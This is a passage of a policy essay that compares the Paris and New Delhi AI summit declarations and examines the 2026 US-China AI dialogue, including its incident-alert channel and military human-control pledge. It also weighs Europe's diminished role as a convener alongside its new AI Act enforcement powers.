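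In her article for CEPA, Anda Bologa attributes the breadth of the coalition to how little the declaration demands. It is wide "by design", she writes, because its playbooks and guiding principles create no firm expectations about testing, disclosure or liability. She contrasts this with a "more prescriptive approach" in Paris, but the Paris statement did not create such expectations either. Undemanding terms may be necessary to get both the United States and China to sign. China did not sign the ministers' text in Seoul, the most demanding of the series, which is consistent with that. But such terms were not sufficient in Paris, where the United States did not sign.

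A change in wording is the explanation for the American signature that best fits the record. India removed or weakened everything that the Americans had reportedly objected to in Paris, and the Americans then signed, although their public position on global governance had not changed. India showed that a host could make these changes and still keep a large coalition, including most of the developing countries that had signed in Paris.

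Britain's signature in New Delhi also makes it harder to accept that its stated objections to the Paris text were the deciding reason it refused to sign in 2025. Downing Street had complained that the Paris statement was too weak on global governance and national security. Yet Britain signed the New Delhi text, which has nothing on global governance and whose reference to "security in AI systems" could mean little more than protecting them from hackers. Britain has now made the same choice as the United States at every summit, and Paris is the only one where either refused, although Britain's role as a host accounts for two of its signatures.

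### Why four cases cannot settle it

Four summits are too few to separate five explanations, especially since the host, the text, Washington's relations with the host and the administration's experience in office all changed between Paris and New Delhi. Isolating the host's effect would have required France to present the New Delhi text to the same American officials, or India to present the Paris text to them.

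The cases are also not independent. India had co-chaired the Paris summit and knew what Washington had turned down there, so its negotiators could draft a text to avoid another refusal, an advantage the French did not have.

The host and the wording overlap as explanations, because the host has a large say in the wording. India was willing to drop "inclusive" from the declaration even while it covered the capital in posters with that word. France kept its themes after the press reported that they would probably keep the United States from signing. If it mattered that India was the host, the main reason may have been its willingness to make concessions, which other hosts could imitate.

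All 27 EU governments, including France, endorsed the New Delhi text, so they were evidently willing to sign something so thin. But according to DGA Group, the EU reportedly withheld support from some of the summit's projects because it thought they duplicated the UN's work. A European host would therefore have had to drop some of the EU's aims to present the same declaration, and even then it might not have received as much goodwill from Washington as India did.

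Switzerland, a European country outside the EU, will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. If it persuaded both the United States and China to sign a text like New Delhi's, the argument about European hosts would become even weaker. Singh and colleagues suggest that the Swiss should go further and open discussions on an international institution, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, to independently audit AI models. Any host would find it much harder to get both countries to sign a text containing that proposal, because they would have to decide whether to let outsiders examine their most advanced systems.

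## What part Europe had once Washington and Beijing talked directly

The United States and China opened a direct channel on AI in September 2026 without a European host, seven months after both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. Their officials met in New York on 20 September, and by the end of that week the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a way to communicate about serious incidents.

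### From Beijing to New York

In May 2026, Donald Trump made the first visit to China by an American president in nine years, according to Fudan University (2026). Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reports that he and Xi Jinping discussed AI regulation and agreed to start talks between their governments. Specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how much the new channels would achieve. By July, the two sides were planning a September meeting on the risks of frontier models, which would be the first official talks on AI since Trump returned to office.

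The meeting at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters lasted about eight hours. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the top American trade official, Jamieson Greer, met a Chinese team led by Vice-Premier He Lifeng. eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026) reports that Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for any incident "that rises up to a national security level from AI". *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two sides kept American chip export controls out of the talks and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal.

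Beijing accepted within days, during Xi's state visit to Washington. The White House fact sheet, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), has three sentences on AI. They establish a dialogue on "risks and benefits", promise another exchange by November and announce a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) uses nearly the same wording and lists AI seventh.

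On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report. Ministers had planned something similar in Seoul in 2024, in a text China did not sign. Bessent's was an American expectation that went beyond the September texts, which mention only an exchange of views and the incident channel.

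A week later, the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Berkowitz had already pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would count.

### Shenzhen and the unwritten agreement

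Trump and Xi met again for about an hour on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). In September he had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

Bessent described an agreement on military AI in a television interview the next day, covered by Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" made with AI. He then put it more narrowly, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Under the narrower version, a commander could order an attack and leave autonomous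 weapons to choose the targets.

Voice of America reported in November 2026 that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. In China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, but the account does not mention military decisions. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

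The two governments' accounts compare as follows:

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel for incidents | Agreed | Agreed |
| Testing models before release | Bessent expected an exchange of best practices | Absent from the list of September outcomes |
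| Human control | Humans involved in military decisions | AI should always remain under human control |

According to Berkowitz, the White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese list says "AI" throughout. The incident channel is the best-supported result, because both governments announced it in writing and in almost identical words. Bessent may have described the military agreement accurately, but so far the only evidence for it is statements by American officials.

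### Whether any European government took part

Europe had no reported part in these meetings. AFP's report on the New York talks, carried by eNCA, names only American and Chinese officials, and neither of Xinhua's two official accounts mentions France, the EU or any other European government. No European government hosted the talks, and the leaders met in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. A European government may have encouraged the talks privately, since diplomats do not always disclose such advice.

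European governments had hosted earlier rounds of the US-China trade talks that later took in AI. China's Commerce Ministry described the September meeting as the first AI dialogue held under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). American and Chinese negotiators had set up that mechanism in Geneva in May 2025 and held later rounds that year in London, Stockholm and Madrid. The 2025 talks were mostly about tariffs, though, and hosting them did not in itself give European governments a say in what the two sides agreed.

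Geneva was also where the Biden administration held its AI talks with China in 2024, and where unofficial contacts continued. In Brookings' *From Geneva*, a conversation on the sidelines of a UN conference there, Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman drew on seven years of unofficial dialogue about AI and national security to discuss American and Chinese concerns about AI-enabled cyber and biological risks. Such contacts may have prepared officials for the September talks, in which case much of the credit belongs to the American and Chinese experts who kept meeting.

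### What France did after Paris

France kept up relations with both powers after the Paris summit, but separately. The joint statement from Emmanuel Macron's visit to China in December 2025 left out the Paris text. Two months later, France was one of many governments to endorse India's declaration.

France's best opportunity to convene other governments in 2026 was its presidency of the G7, the group of rich democracies. The G7 could help France coordinate its AI policy with Washington, but China is not a member. A host can invite outsiders to a G7 summit, but the members write the group's statements, so a G7 agreement on AI could not have been a shared American and Chinese text. Beijing had also complained in 2025 about "ideological dividing lines" and was unlikely to see a club of democracies as neutral.

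The initiatives launched in Paris did no better at involving both governments. Neither the United States nor China was a founding member of the public-interest AI platform, and the Chinese companies in the coalition on sustainable AI can't commit their government to a policy. In New Delhi, the American delegation criticised the UN dialogue that the Paris signatories had supported.

The summit series kept both the United States and China involved. France deserves some credit for handing India a series still viable enough for both countries to sign a text the next year, but India got their signatures by removing much of what France had wanted.

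### The case that the powers need no host

If Washington and Beijing talk whenever their own interests require it, a European convener adds little. This view fits the reasons Bessent gave for the dialogue, which were to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". AFP wrote that growing fears of AI wiping out humanity gave the two rivals a rare incentive to cooperate.

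According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators said Washington had asked for the talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at its Shanghai conference in July. The commentators had an obvious reason to prefer this less flattering account of Washington's motives, but both explanations attribute the talks to what the United States wanted for itself, and neither depends on a mediator.

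The best evidence for this argument comes from 2024. In September, nearly 100 countries took part in a summit on military AI in Seoul. China did not sign the summit's non-binding "Blueprint for Action", which called for human control over actions concerning nuclear weapons (AFP, *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons*, 2024). Two months later, Xi met Joe Biden in Lima, and the White House said both leaders had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons*, 2024).

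The principle and the governments in Beijing and Washington were the same in both months, but the forum had changed. This comparison is cleaner than the one between Paris and New Delhi, where a year passed and the text was rewritten, but it isn't perfect. The Seoul blueprint dealt with military AI in general, so China may have objected to another part of it. China may also have preferred to make the concession to Biden, who could offer something in return, rather than to a large meeting that could not.

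In Shenzhen, on the day he discussed guardrails with Xi, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts the two leaders, but the safety cooperation Xi asked for was also between the two countries. Trump could reject global rules and still accept a private arrangement with China, because it would give no other country a say over American companies.

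Direct talks are also more frequent than the AI summits. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, while the AI summits have come roughly six to twelve months apart. The two leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). They can also settle AI issues alongside tariffs and farm exports, whereas France could offer neither of them anything comparable.

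### The case for a wider forum

The direct talks depend heavily on the people holding them. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", an assurance that does not cover their successors. The Biden administration held the Geneva talks in May 2024, and more than two years passed before the Trump administration held its own. During that time, officials from both countries attended the summits in Paris and New Delhi, though there is no sign that they negotiated with each other about severe risks at either.

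Placing AI inside the trade consultations adds another weakness. Ng reports that the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. If it collapsed, the AI dialogue could end too, even if the danger of an accident had grown. Both governments could decide to protect the incident channel from their trade disputes, but they have announced no such safeguard.

The best argument for a wider forum is that so little is public about the agreements between Washington and Beijing. Other governments can read only three sentences about the September agreement, and for the military one they have only American descriptions. They can't tell what either power has promised, so they can't hold it to the promise or prepare for what happens if it fails. Summit statements are weak, but they are public, so critics can quote China's endorsement of "human rights based" AI back at it.

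The channel also connects only Washington and Beijing. A dangerous American or Chinese model could do damage in Kenya or Poland, but nothing in the September texts obliges either power to warn those countries. The two sides also do not trust each other enough to be frank. Bessent praised the military agreement, but in the same interview he called Chinese models used in cyberattacks "dangerous" and said the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead. A wider group could decide what counts as a serious incident and what an alert should contain, and the two powers could then adopt those definitions without having to accept each other's.

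However, the wider forums have a discouraging record. The governments in Paris dropped the work on thresholds that they had promised in Seoul, and those in New Delhi named no risks. Though vague, the bilateral channel deals with dangerous incidents more directly than the text from either summit. The need for a wider forum also doesn't mean that Europe has to host it, since the UN or India could host the same discussion.

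The first argument has better evidence on how talks begin, since Washington and Beijing did not need a European host to start discussing AI in 2026. The second is right that their agreement leaves most of the world uninformed and that a wider forum would be useful, but it does not yet show that the two powers would let such a forum keep other countries informed.

### Whether enforcing the AI Act helps

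The EU gained new influence while these talks were being prepared. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month.

This partly answers the complaint that Europe has nothing Washington needs. American developers want European customers, and their government has an interest in how the Commission uses its powers. Testing models could also help European officials learn about severe risks for themselves, after depending heavily on what companies, Britain and the United States told them. The Act also covers Chinese developers who sell in Europe, so the EU can say that it treats both countries alike.

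But having influence over a company is different from having its government's trust. In Paris, JD Vance had attacked European technology laws before the Commission could fine anyone under these rules, and any large penalty on an American developer would put the EU in a dispute with Washington. The Commission would then be asking the Americans to compromise at a summit while it investigated their companies. The new powers probably make the EU more important to any agreement on AI but less suitable to broker one. Switzerland, which hosts the next summit, is outside the EU and takes no part in enforcing the Act.
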